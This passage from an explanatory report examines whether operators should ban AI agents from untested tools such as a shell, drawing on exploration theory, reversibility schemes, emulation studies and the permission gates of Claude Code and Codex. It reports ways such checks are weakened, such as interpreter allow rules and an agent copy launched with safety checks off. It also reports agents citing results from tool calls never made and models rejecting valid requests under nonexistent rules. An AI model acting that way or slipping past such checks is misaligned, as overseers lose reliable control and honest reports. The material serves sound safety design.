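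With L = 1 and 10,000 tasks, an agent that commits even once has a 50% chance of losing 9,999, so its expected regret is at least about 5,000. An agent that never commits has a 50% chance of missing a gain of 1 on each of the 10,000 tasks, so its expected regret is 5,000. Either way, its regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so its average loss per task never falls towards zero.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that in this situation the agent must abstain every time. Their proof does not quite support that. With L = 1, committing once and then acting on the result leads to almost the same average loss as never committing, and with a smaller L the loss is smaller. To prefer abstaining in these cases, an operator has to judge that one disaster is worse than the same total lost in small amounts. Many operators would agree with that judgement, but the theorem does not establish it.

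Their positive result lies between these extremes. The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar task, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm. If the tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per task falls towards zero as T grows.

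The algorithm is safe because losses inside the trusted region are limited. For 10,000 tasks the radius is about 9.2, so with L = 1 the loss from a mistake is at most about 9 or 10. In effect, the algorithm explores only where losses are bounded, which is the condition ordinary exploration requires.

The guarantee is weak when a task has many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret inside the region grows as

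T^((n + 1) / (n + 2))

where n is the number of features. The exponent is 0.67 with one feature, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. At an exponent of 1, the agent would do no better per task as it gained experience. The logarithms matter too. With one feature and every constant set to 1, the guarantee only becomes better than always abstaining after about 24 million tasks, or 200 years of the running example. It is an upper limit on regret, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the limit itself offers an operator little reassurance.

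Two of the assumptions also fit forbidden tools badly. The agent must start with a kind of task where committing is known to help, but an operator may not know of one for a tool that nobody has tried. Results must also change gradually between similar tasks, but two shell commands that differ by one character can do entirely different things.

### Agents that must try everything

Liaw and Plaut show what can go wrong with early trials. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens to an agent that never entirely stops exploring. Their theorem has two conditions:

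1. The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward approaches the best available from wherever it then is.
2. The agent's true environment contains no heaven, meaning that its prospects never approach the maximum possible reward forever.

Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

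The proof begins by showing that an agent that is optimal in every environment must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after 50 attempts. There is a possible environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must try again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding it is at most 82% after 200 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

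Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a weaker version for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. In simulations on a small grid with traps, three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into a trap.

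If the event is an agent destroying a customer's database through the shell, a permanent and reliable ban on the shell makes that event inaccessible. An asymptotically optimal agent would still keep requesting the shell forever, so the database would be safe only while the ban held. However, the theorem gives no timescale, and a disaster that is certain to happen eventually may be very unlikely in the first 10,000 tasks.

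More importantly, the theorem applies only to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment. The language-model agents in Choi and colleagues' experiment, which picked a peer within a few rounds and stopped testing the other, are far from that. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its surroundings and maximises its expected reward, isn't asymptotically optimal either, because it may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk.

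Cohen and colleagues show why an agent should eventually stop exploring, using a simplified agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a 50% chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives a reward of 1 every time from some unknown step onwards, which is more likely to be early than late. Rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a trial at step 100 has failed, there is about a 99% chance that the second action never gives a reward, and one more trial would have an expected value of at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent should therefore stop trying the second action, even though nothing in this example is dangerous.

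An agent that stops exploring can still cause a disaster by acting on a mistaken belief. But the theorem does not rule out agents that try a few things, learn what they can and give up on the rest.

### The case for an absolute ban

An operator who wants to forbid even one real trial of a tool can argue from three premises:

1. A single use of the tool could do severe harm that nobody can undo or make up for.
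2. Before the first trial, nobody can show that the probability of this harm is low enough.
3. The most that the tool could gain is limited.

If all three conditions hold, the possible loss is greater than any benefit the trials could bring, and the agent should never use the tool on real systems.

The first premise is often true of some uses of a tool and false of others. A shell that can only read public files cannot delete a database. In such cases, the argument supports a ban on the dangerous uses if something outside the model can reliably separate them from the rest. The word "severe" also matters in this premise, because people constantly do trivial things that they can't undo.

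A person can always name a probability, but this obvious objection to the second premise is weak when the decision depends on which defensible figure they choose. An operator might put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 per trial and calculate an expected loss from it. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally defensible, the calculation may favour the trial at one figure and the ban at the other. By the rule of three, sandbox trials narrow this range only slowly, and their results apply only to similar conditions. Operators can often do better by removing the means of harm. If the agent's account has no permission to write to the database, for example, they don't need thousands of trials to show that commands run from that account will rarely delete the database.

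The risk of irreparable harm justifies forbidding a tool only if the tool adds appreciably to the risk the operator already accepts from the default tools. Every tool has some chance of causing such harm, since even a permitted file edit could break the settings of a hospital's alarm system. If any chance of it justified a ban, the operator would have to ban the default tools as well.

The third premise usually holds if the tool's only purpose is to complete more tasks. In the running example, the shell could add at most 2,000 successes a month. The premise fails if the tool could also prevent irreparable harm. Suppose an attacker is copying customers' records and only a shell command would cut off the connection in time. A ban could then lead to the same kind of loss as a bad trial, so both of the operator's options could again be Heaven or Hell. An emergency procedure in which a person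 runs the command deals with this case without letting the agent experiment.

The argument is therefore sound for some uses of some tools, but only while its premises hold. An operator who starts keeping reliable backups, for example, should reconsider a ban meant to prevent data loss.

### What 200 trials are worth

When a disaster would be costly but not beyond price, the operator can compare what the trials might gain with what they might lose. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the shell would succeed on 10 percentage points more tasks than the default tools, and otherwise it has no advantage. If the operator will use the answer for 10,000 tasks, it is worth

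0.3 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 300 tasks

This assumes that the trials give the right answer and that the operator adopts the shell only if it is better. Now suppose that each of 200 trials has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The expected number of disasters is 0.2, so the trials are worth running only if one disaster costs less than

300 / 0.2 = 1,500 tasks

The table gives the greatest harm per disaster, measured in completed tasks, at which the 200 trials break even. This threshold rises with the number of tasks that benefit from the answer and falls as the risk grows.

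| Tasks that benefit | Risk of 1 in 1,000 per trial | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one month) | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 120,000 (one year) | 18,000 | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 1,200,000 (ten years) | 180,000 | 1,800,000 | 18,000,000 |

For any fixed loss, a long enough horizon therefore justifies the trials. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the same is true in their model, where a given error is catastrophic only for a fixed number of tasks and stops being catastrophic when that number is large enough. But a long horizon is hard to guarantee, because the operator may replace the model or the tools within months.

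The calculation also leaves out disasters after the trials. If the shell is better and the operator adopts it for 10,000 tasks at the same risk of 1 in 1,000 per task, the expected number of disasters is 10. Including these lowers the threshold from 1,500 tasks to about 94. A longer horizon barely raises it, and never above 100, because the disasters accumulate along with the gains.

The figure of 1,500 is therefore right only if the danger ends when the trials do, for instance because the trials show the operator which commands to block. But if each trial carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, there is an 82% chance that 200 trials pass without one, and the operator then learns little about what would cause a disaster.

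Some disasters do more harm the longer the horizon is. Suppose a disaster would close the operator's business when the agent has N tasks ahead, of which the default tools would have completed 0.8 × N. An 18% chance of disaster then loses about 0.145 × N completed tasks on average, compared with an expected gain of 0.03 × N from the trials. Both amounts are proportional to N, so the trials aren't worth running at any horizon. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per trial, the expected loss falls to about 0.016 × N, which is less than the gain, so even a risk of losing everything the operator has can be worth taking if it is low enough.

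If no number of completed tasks could make up for the harm, there is no threshold, because any positive probability multiplied by an unbounded loss outweighs any limited gain. An absolute ban rests on this assumption. Operators should make it sparingly, since it would also rule out default tools that carry even the slightest risk of the same harm. The assumption is most plausible when the victims are other people, because an operator may choose to risk its own business to complete more tasks but has no right to risk a customer's life or privacy.

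### Which harms can be undone

Reversibility seems a natural way to separate the tools an agent may try from those it may not. In a November preprint, *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of action and suggest a rule for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone |
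| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

An exploration budget makes sense for R2, where the operator knows the consequences of a mistake. An absolute ban on unsupervised trials might be appropriate for R4. The system also assigns calls it does not recognise to R4, so it treats an unknown action as irreversible until someone supplies evidence to the contrary.

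Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A deleted file with a backup appears to meet all three conditions, but the timing of the recovery matters. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when a colleague edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging procedure left the file alone for a person to sort out. The operator also has to confirm that the backup exists before the agent acts, and keep it where the agent cannot delete it, because deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible.

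A sent email is harder to classify. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which uses a similar set of four classes, calls it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. The classifications differ because Zhai and colleagues ask whether the agent can still produce an acceptable result for its user, while Waghmare and Sufi ask whether it can restore the world to its earlier state. Neither label shows how serious the harm is. A correction is enough for an email with the wrong meeting time, but not for one with a patient's test results attached.

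Restoring a backup cannot undo the leak of a secret, because the harm is that someone else now has a copy. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't retrieve what an intruder has already taken, and a medical history can't be changed the way a password can. The first premise of the case for a ban is strongest for disclosures of this kind.

These classes are hard to assign consistently. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools, lists 203 as having some effect, and puts 115 of those (57%) in R4. Sufi then rated 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the operator's system as much as on the tool.

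In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) test an automatic barrier based on reversibility. Before an agent makes a change, their system looks for a series of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. A step that exactly reverses the change scores at or near 1, one that only compensates for it scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the action gets 0.81, just above the cutoff of 0.80. A single irreversible effect reduces the score to 0, and the system blocks the call.

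Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores of the two that had done best without the barrier fell. At the shop, the system often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects on the outside world, although customers can legitimately ask for both. One model's score there fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

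A simplified version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087 on the airline tasks, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that searching for a way to undo each action works better than blocking nearly every change. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented.

Reversibility helps an operator decide which actions need a closer look, but banning every irreversible action would stop an agent from accepting a returned pair of shoes. An operator should reserve absolute bans for actions whose effects are irreversible and severe. Changing the tool can often make an action reversible. Zhai and colleagues recommend building in ways to undo actions and leaving irreversible steps until last. An email system could hold each message for an hour before sending it, and a delete command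 could move files to a folder that the agent cannot empty. Until the hour is up or a person empties the folder, a mistaken trial wastes only the time needed to reverse it.

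## Learning about a forbidden tool without letting the agent use it

An operator who won't allow even one real trial can still gather evidence about the shell. People may already use it on similar tasks, and a mentor can act in the agent's place. The agent can also write commands without running them, or practise on an imitation of the shell. These methods give only indirect evidence of how the agent itself would do with the real shell.

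### Records of human use

Suppose the operator's engineers used the shell last month on 500 tasks like the agent's and completed 475 of them, or 95%. Their records show that the shell can do this work, which commands the work requires and what damage the engineers did. The agent might still do much worse with the shell, because engineers pick tasks that suit it, work differently from agents and know things the agent doesn't.

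The choice of tasks is the easiest of these problems to correct. The operator can assign tasks to engineers at random, some with the shell and some without, as in a forced trial. The result then applies to ordinary tasks, but it still measures how engineers perform with the shell rather than how the agent would.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired professionals with four agent set-ups on 16 office and engineering tasks. At a coarse level, 83% of their steps matched. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design work, while people mostly used tools with windows and menus. In finer detail, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used programs and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. Records of engineers typing commands are therefore a better guide to an agent's shell use than records of people doing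 the same job by clicking.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. An operator would be unlikely to anticipate this kind of error from human records. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Learning from experts is harder when they act on knowledge that is hidden from the learner. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that methods that copy experts usually assume the learner can see everything the expert acted on. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who steers round an obstacle that a robot can't see, so the robot learns to make the same detour when nothing is in the way. According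 to *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), records may omit what people knew because of privacy rules, because the data a system collects keep changing, or because nobody wrote it down.

With a forbidden tool, this can make the records too optimistic. Suppose the engineers know which servers their colleagues are working on and use the shell only on the others, where it succeeds 95% of the time. On a busy server it would succeed 50% of the time. If half the servers are busy and the agent can't tell which, its success rate is

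0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

This is below the default tools' 80%, although every shell result in the records comes from the 95% group. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking engineers to note why they used or avoided the shell might.

A learner can sometimes work out hidden facts during a task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) finds that this helps learners that practise the task themselves, while learners that only study records remain stuck with the consequences of their early mistakes. An agent that is forbidden to use a tool cannot practise with it.

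### A mentor who acts in the agent's place

Human records contain whatever people happened to do, but an agent with a mentor can ask for help where it has most to learn. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem on agents that must try everything appeared earlier, designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it would otherwise explore, it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result.

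Mentee starts with a probability for every explanation of its surroundings that a computer program could express, and for each way the mentor might behave. It updates these probabilities as it observes results. The information gained from an observation is

information gain = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

summed over all the explanations. Mentee can't know this before the mentor acts, so it uses the average gain it expects. Its probability of deferring at any step is

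Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × V(m,k) / m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0 to m − 1

Here V(m,k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions, and η sets how readily it defers to the mentor. The formula includes several values of m because some facts emerge only after the mentor has taken several steps in a row. The fractions add up to 1, so the total is never more than 1. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action it currently believes will bring the most reward.

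Cohen and colleagues also calculate the expected information gain for a simple bandit. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so the agent asks for help less often over time. If the agent starts by treating every success rate for the shell as equally likely, it can expect to learn about 40 times as much from the first mentored use as from one after 100 trials.

The probability that Mentee defers provably falls towards zero, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and can't gain more information than that. Mentee's expected future reward is also provably at least as high, in the long run, as the mentor's would be from the same position. The proofs assume that rewards far in the future count for little and that the mentor's true way of behaving is among those Mentee considers.

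The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever, while dispensers had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It is encouraging that a mentor can apparently be unskilled as long as it is safe, but a small grid is much simpler than a customer's server. Mentee is also an idealised design, and the researchers could only approximate it even on the grid.

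How much Mentee learns depends on the mentor. If the mentor never uses the shell, Mentee can satisfy both theorems without learning anything about it. The operator would have to find a mentor who sometimes uses the shell and does so safely, just as a mentor for flying should be a pilot, an example Cohen and colleagues give.

The theorems also don't guarantee safety when Mentee acts alone. It may draw the wrong conclusion from what it has seen and take a disastrous action that it thinks is best. An operator using something like Mentee therefore has to keep the ban in force whenever the mentor isn't acting. A stricter method by Kosoy, which the paper also describes, takes an action in a given situation only after the mentor has taken it there. This method requires a limited number of situations, each fully visible to the agent.

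The agent could also choose its own actions while a mentor vetoes the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger. But they worry that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it.

### Proposals without execution

The agent can do a task with its default tools and separately write the shell command it would have used. The customer still gets the usual service. The operator learns more from these commands than from a count of refused calls, because the agent proposes one for every task in a sample.

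One command often isn't enough to judge, since the agent would normally read its output before writing the next. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, has the model write a whole script instead of acting directly. People can inspect the script before it runs, and it runs predictably even if the model would write a different one next time. But a script written without seeing any output may be worse than the agent's usual step-by-step work.

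A reviewer's judgement shows whether a fault is visible in the command. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automatic reviewer detects such faults. Fixed rules caught every call with a missing argument or a value of the wrong type. Language models caught between 63% and 71% of calls whose values had the right form but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool needed its stock-market symbol. The models accepted every correct call.

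These errors can matter a great deal once a call runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared runs of the same task with and without a single wrong but correctly formatted value in the first tool call. The wrong value raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, or 22 points, according to checks of the calls and their results. A panel of language-model judges put the increase at 2.5 points. The judges were rating completed runs, so there is little reason to expect such judges to do better with a command that nobody has run.

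Gurram also found agents reporting results from tools they had never called, in up to 42.5% of runs for the worst model. The main cause was software that accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. In a trial where the agent only proposes commands, the program has to stop the model once it has written the command, or the log may fill with made-up results.

A reviewer who runs the command gets a real result and takes a real risk. Suppose the agent writes 400 proposals, reviewers reject 100 and run the other 300, and 270 succeed. The success rate on approved commands is 90%. If the agent had run all 400, it would have succeeded on somewhere between 67.5% and 92.5%, because nobody knows what the rejected commands would have done. If the operator plans to keep the reviewers and do the rejected tasks with the default tools, the estimate is

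(270 + 0.8 × 100) / 400 = 87.5%

provided the default tools do as well on those tasks as on others. The results support supervised use of the shell much more directly than unsupervised use. They also say nothing about harm from rejected commands, which are probably the worst ones. And where a command could do irreparable harm, a reviewer shouldn't run it on a live system either, though running it in a sandbox may be acceptable.

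### Emulated tools

In emulation, a language model generates the tool's response. The agent sends a command, the model writes what the shell would have printed, and the agent carries on as if the command had run. Unlike an ordinary sandbox, an emulator doesn't run the command. Ruan and colleagues used this approach in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, an early attempt to find dangerous behaviour in agents without building every tool.

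An emulator can work from little more than a tool's documentation, like the one in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including a terminal. The operator can tell the model to simulate a machine with a nearly full disk and see how the agent responds when an installation fails halfway. One of the team's reasons for using simulation is that some operations are irreversible.

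Recent tests show that a model can give a convincing reply while emulating a tool incorrectly. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a tool's program code, the exact state of the system and a call to the tool. They asked the models to predict the reply and the new state, then checked the predictions by running the code. The models got the state right at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

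Accuracy fell quickly as calls became more complicated. In a larger set of 1,300 calls, the models got 53% to 81% right when one item changed, 22% to 39% when two did, and 1% to 6% when five did. They sometimes rejected valid requests based on rules that didn't exist. When asked to add three wildlife sightings, one model called them duplicates although they were about 12 days apart, and three others rejected valid latitudes. When three or more items changed and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave a correct reply at least half the time, so an agent using such an emulator would have no sign of the error.

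The scoring was strict enough to count a prediction as wrong if it missed a time stamp the model couldn't have known, so some of these failures wouldn't matter to an operator. Newer models may also do better, although letting the same seven models reason at length raised the range only to 19–25%. But the models had the tool's complete code, which an operator could hardly supply for every program that a shell can run.

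Small errors also build up over a task. If an emulator simulates each one-item change correctly 65% of the time and its errors are independent, its simulated state will be exact after three such changes only 27% of the time.

Keeping an explicit record of the state helps. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, built an emulator that turns recorded sessions into a reference book on how a system behaves. It separately tracks what has happened in the current session, so if the agent deletes a file, a later attempt to read it should fail. Agents using this emulator produced more actions that were valid when repeated in the real environment than agents using a conventional one. However, the multi-step tests used text games, and the terminal tests covered only one response at a time. The method also needs recordings of the tool in use, which under a ban would have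 to come from engineers.

Ordinary program code may be a better way to simulate a tool with a limited set of functions. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office software Lark with 50 real sessions, half of them failures. A baseline simulator gave generic error messages, while the paper's code-based simulator reproduced the server's specific ones, which an agent needs to recover sensibly from an error.

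Emulation is most useful for finding out what an agent would attempt. If the agent tries to delete unrelated files in eight of 200 emulated tasks, that is worrying even though the files weren't real. If it never tries, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on how often it would, but only in situations the emulator can create convincingly.

An emulated success rate deserves less trust. In one of the Gecko tests, a language model judged whether an agent had completed its tasks. With real tool results, it recognised 96.7% of successes, and with simulated results 91.3%. In both cases it passed 12.5% of failures. At the simulated rates, an agent that truly succeeds on 80% of tasks would appear to succeed on

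0.913 × 80% + 0.125 × 20% = 75.5%

An operator comparing this with the default tools' 80% would wrongly conclude that the shell was worse. The operator could correct for the judge's error rates if they were known, but Zhang and colleagues got those rates from a benchmark with a known right answer for each task. For a forbidden shell, the operator would have to guess the correction. The emulator's responses also have the same extrapolation error as any other prediction about an untried tool.

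Simulation can still improve an agent that later uses real tools. When GPT-4o first tried its calls in the Gecko simulator, its score on a standard tool-use test rose from 76.9% to 84.6%. But an agent banned from using a tool never makes the real calls that could expose the simulator's mistakes.

### How evidence can change a ban

Evidence of this kind has no effect unless someone is responsible for acting on it. For each ban, the operator should name a person who has the authority to loosen or tighten it and who also answers for any resulting harm. Preferably, that person's performance review doesn't depend on how many tasks the agent completes.

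The ban also needs a review date, because nothing in the agent's log will prompt anyone to reconsider a mistaken ban. The owner should write down the test for lifting the ban before the evidence comes in. Otherwise, the owner could easily lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result.

The operator can then widen access in stages. The figures in the table are examples, and a tool with more dangerous uses would need stricter ones.

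| Stage | What the agent may do | Test for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Write commands that nobody runs on live systems | Reviewers find no severely harmful command among 300 |
| Approved use | Run a command after a person approves it | At least 87% success on 500 tasks, and no command rejected as dangerous |
| Limited use | Run commands alone on low-stakes tasks, within an exploration budget | Wider access needs a new review |

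A success rate of 87% on 500 tasks gives a lower confidence bound of about 81%, just above the default tools' 80%. Reviewers may have approved mostly easy tasks, so the operator should check that the default tools' success rate is 80% on the same kind of task.

Rejections matter more than the harm record in deciding whether to remove the reviewer. If reviewers stop 4% of commands as dangerous and the rest do no harm, the record will show no harm at all. Without the reviewers, an agent that uses the shell on 500 tasks a month would run about 20 dangerous commands in that time. Even if reviewers rejected none of 500 commands, the true rate of dangerous commands could be 0.6%, or three a month. Limited use is therefore sensible only where the operator can tolerate a dangerous command. Uses that could cause severe and irreparable harm should stay at the proposal stage unless someone changes the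 tool to make that harm impossible.

Critics worry that regular reviews create steady pressure to loosen rules. Every monthly report shows the extra tasks that a tool might complete, but never the disaster that the ban prevents. Repeated reviews also make a mistaken decision more likely, because a single favourable review is enough to lift a ban. Suppose the shell is in fact too dangerous, and each quarterly review has an independent 5% chance of clearing it by mistake. Over five years, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 reviews will lift the ban.

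The operator can reduce this problem by making each test stricter. If each review has a 0.25% chance of error, the chance of at least one error over 20 reviews stays below 5%, although each test then needs more data. The owner can also refuse to reopen the question until something relevant has changed, such as the model or the tool's permissions, and can judge all the evidence collected so far instead of only the latest batch. These measures don't remove the commercial pressure, so it matters who owns the ban.

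Supporters reply that evidence can tighten rules too. A batch of proposals might show that the agent often proposes using customer data it doesn't need, which would be a reason to restrict its permitted tools as well. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, were also responses to evidence. But they came after agents had already reached outside systems, whereas one month of good figures can be enough to start a discussion about loosening a rule. To reduce this imbalance, the operator can decide in advance that any severe incident or near miss immediately moves the tool back a stage. If a review is late, the existing restriction should stay in place.

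## Shell access as the hard case

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. One command might list the files in a folder and the next might erase a customer's database, yet both are calls to the same tool. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the shell description given to one coding agent's model. According to that description, the shell's side effects are "anything the command does", and the program around the model does not track which files a command changes.

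The running example has so far given the shell a single success rate and a single harm rate. Both are averages over the commands a particular agent chooses, so a trial of the shell measures the agent's habits as much as the tool. Suppose 5% of an agent's commands act on live systems, 2% of those cause harm, and all other commands are harmless. The shell's harm rate is then 5% × 2%, or 1 in 1,000. If the operator switches to a model that acts on live systems four times as often, the rate rises to 4 in 1,000, although no command has become more dangerous.

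Sorting commands by name helps, but some commands can do more than their class suggests. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks commands before they run, sorts them into nine classes with risk weights from 0 for reading to 1 for destruction. It puts "find", which searches for files, in the reading class, but "find" can also run another program on every file it finds. CARE therefore adds special checks for seven such commands. A command it doesn't recognise gets a weight of 0.35, slightly below the 0.40 for an ordinary download. Waghmare and Sufi's registry, described earlier, treats an unknown action as irreversible, which is the safer assumption for a tool with so many possible commands.

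### Permission to run Python

A script in a language such as Python can delete files, open network connections and start a shell. An operator who forbids the shell but lets the agent run any Python script has therefore forbidden very little. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule blocking certain files applies to the agent's file tools and to common shell commands that read files, but not to a script that opens the files itself.

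Many harmless-looking permissions let an agent run arbitrary code. Some programs run other programs in a prepared environment, so a rule that allows one of them also allows any command passed to it, including one that deletes the current folder. An agent allowed to edit and run a project's tests can run any code by putting it in a test.

Users often grant such permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Another 43% had interpreter rules that the company described as "essentially equivalent in practice" to the rules allowing any command, which 5% had. It's unclear whether the 43% and 5% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Even if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half of that group had in effect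 allowed everything.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with the safety checks turned off.

### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code has several permission modes, which set how much the agent can do without asking. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In bypassPermissions mode, it skips nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Runs started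 by a script begin in Manual mode.

In auto mode, a shell command goes through these steps, as Anthropic documents them:

1. The program applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command.
2. If no rule settles the matter, commands that the program recognises as read-only run at once.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else. By default, attempts to delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder, skip the classifier and lead to a prompt or a denial.
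4. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The rules in the first step match a command's text against a pattern, which makes them predictable but easy to get wrong. A rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub, a code-sharing site, fails to match if the command has an extra space or puts an option before the address. Patterns also cannot express most of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that users had written for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automatic classifier estimated that built-in rules could enforce 16.6% of them, but when people checked a sample, only about a third of its matches were correct, so the true share is probably nearer 6%. Patterns cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because it depends on a file's contents, which no permission pattern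 inspects.

The model-based classifier fills this gap by judging commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes its two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the commands the first flagged and clears most of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a command, and hostile text in a file cannot reach it. The drawback is that the classifier has less information. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

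Users can clear many blocks, but not hard denials, by naming the action and what makes it dangerous and telling the agent that it is allowed. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard denial, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Because a model judges which actions count as hard denials, a hard denial is less certain to block an action than a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces in every mode. An organisation can also set deny rules centrally, and the University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they cannot undo these rules.

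After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A run started by a script may have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at this point, but it now keeps the command blocked and lets the agent continue.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox that restricts what commands can do on the user's own machine, typically by limiting changes to the project folder and blocking the network. Commands within these limits run without review, so they can still damage the project. When the agent needs to go beyond these limits, it requests approval from the user or, with the feature described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, from a separate reviewer agent.

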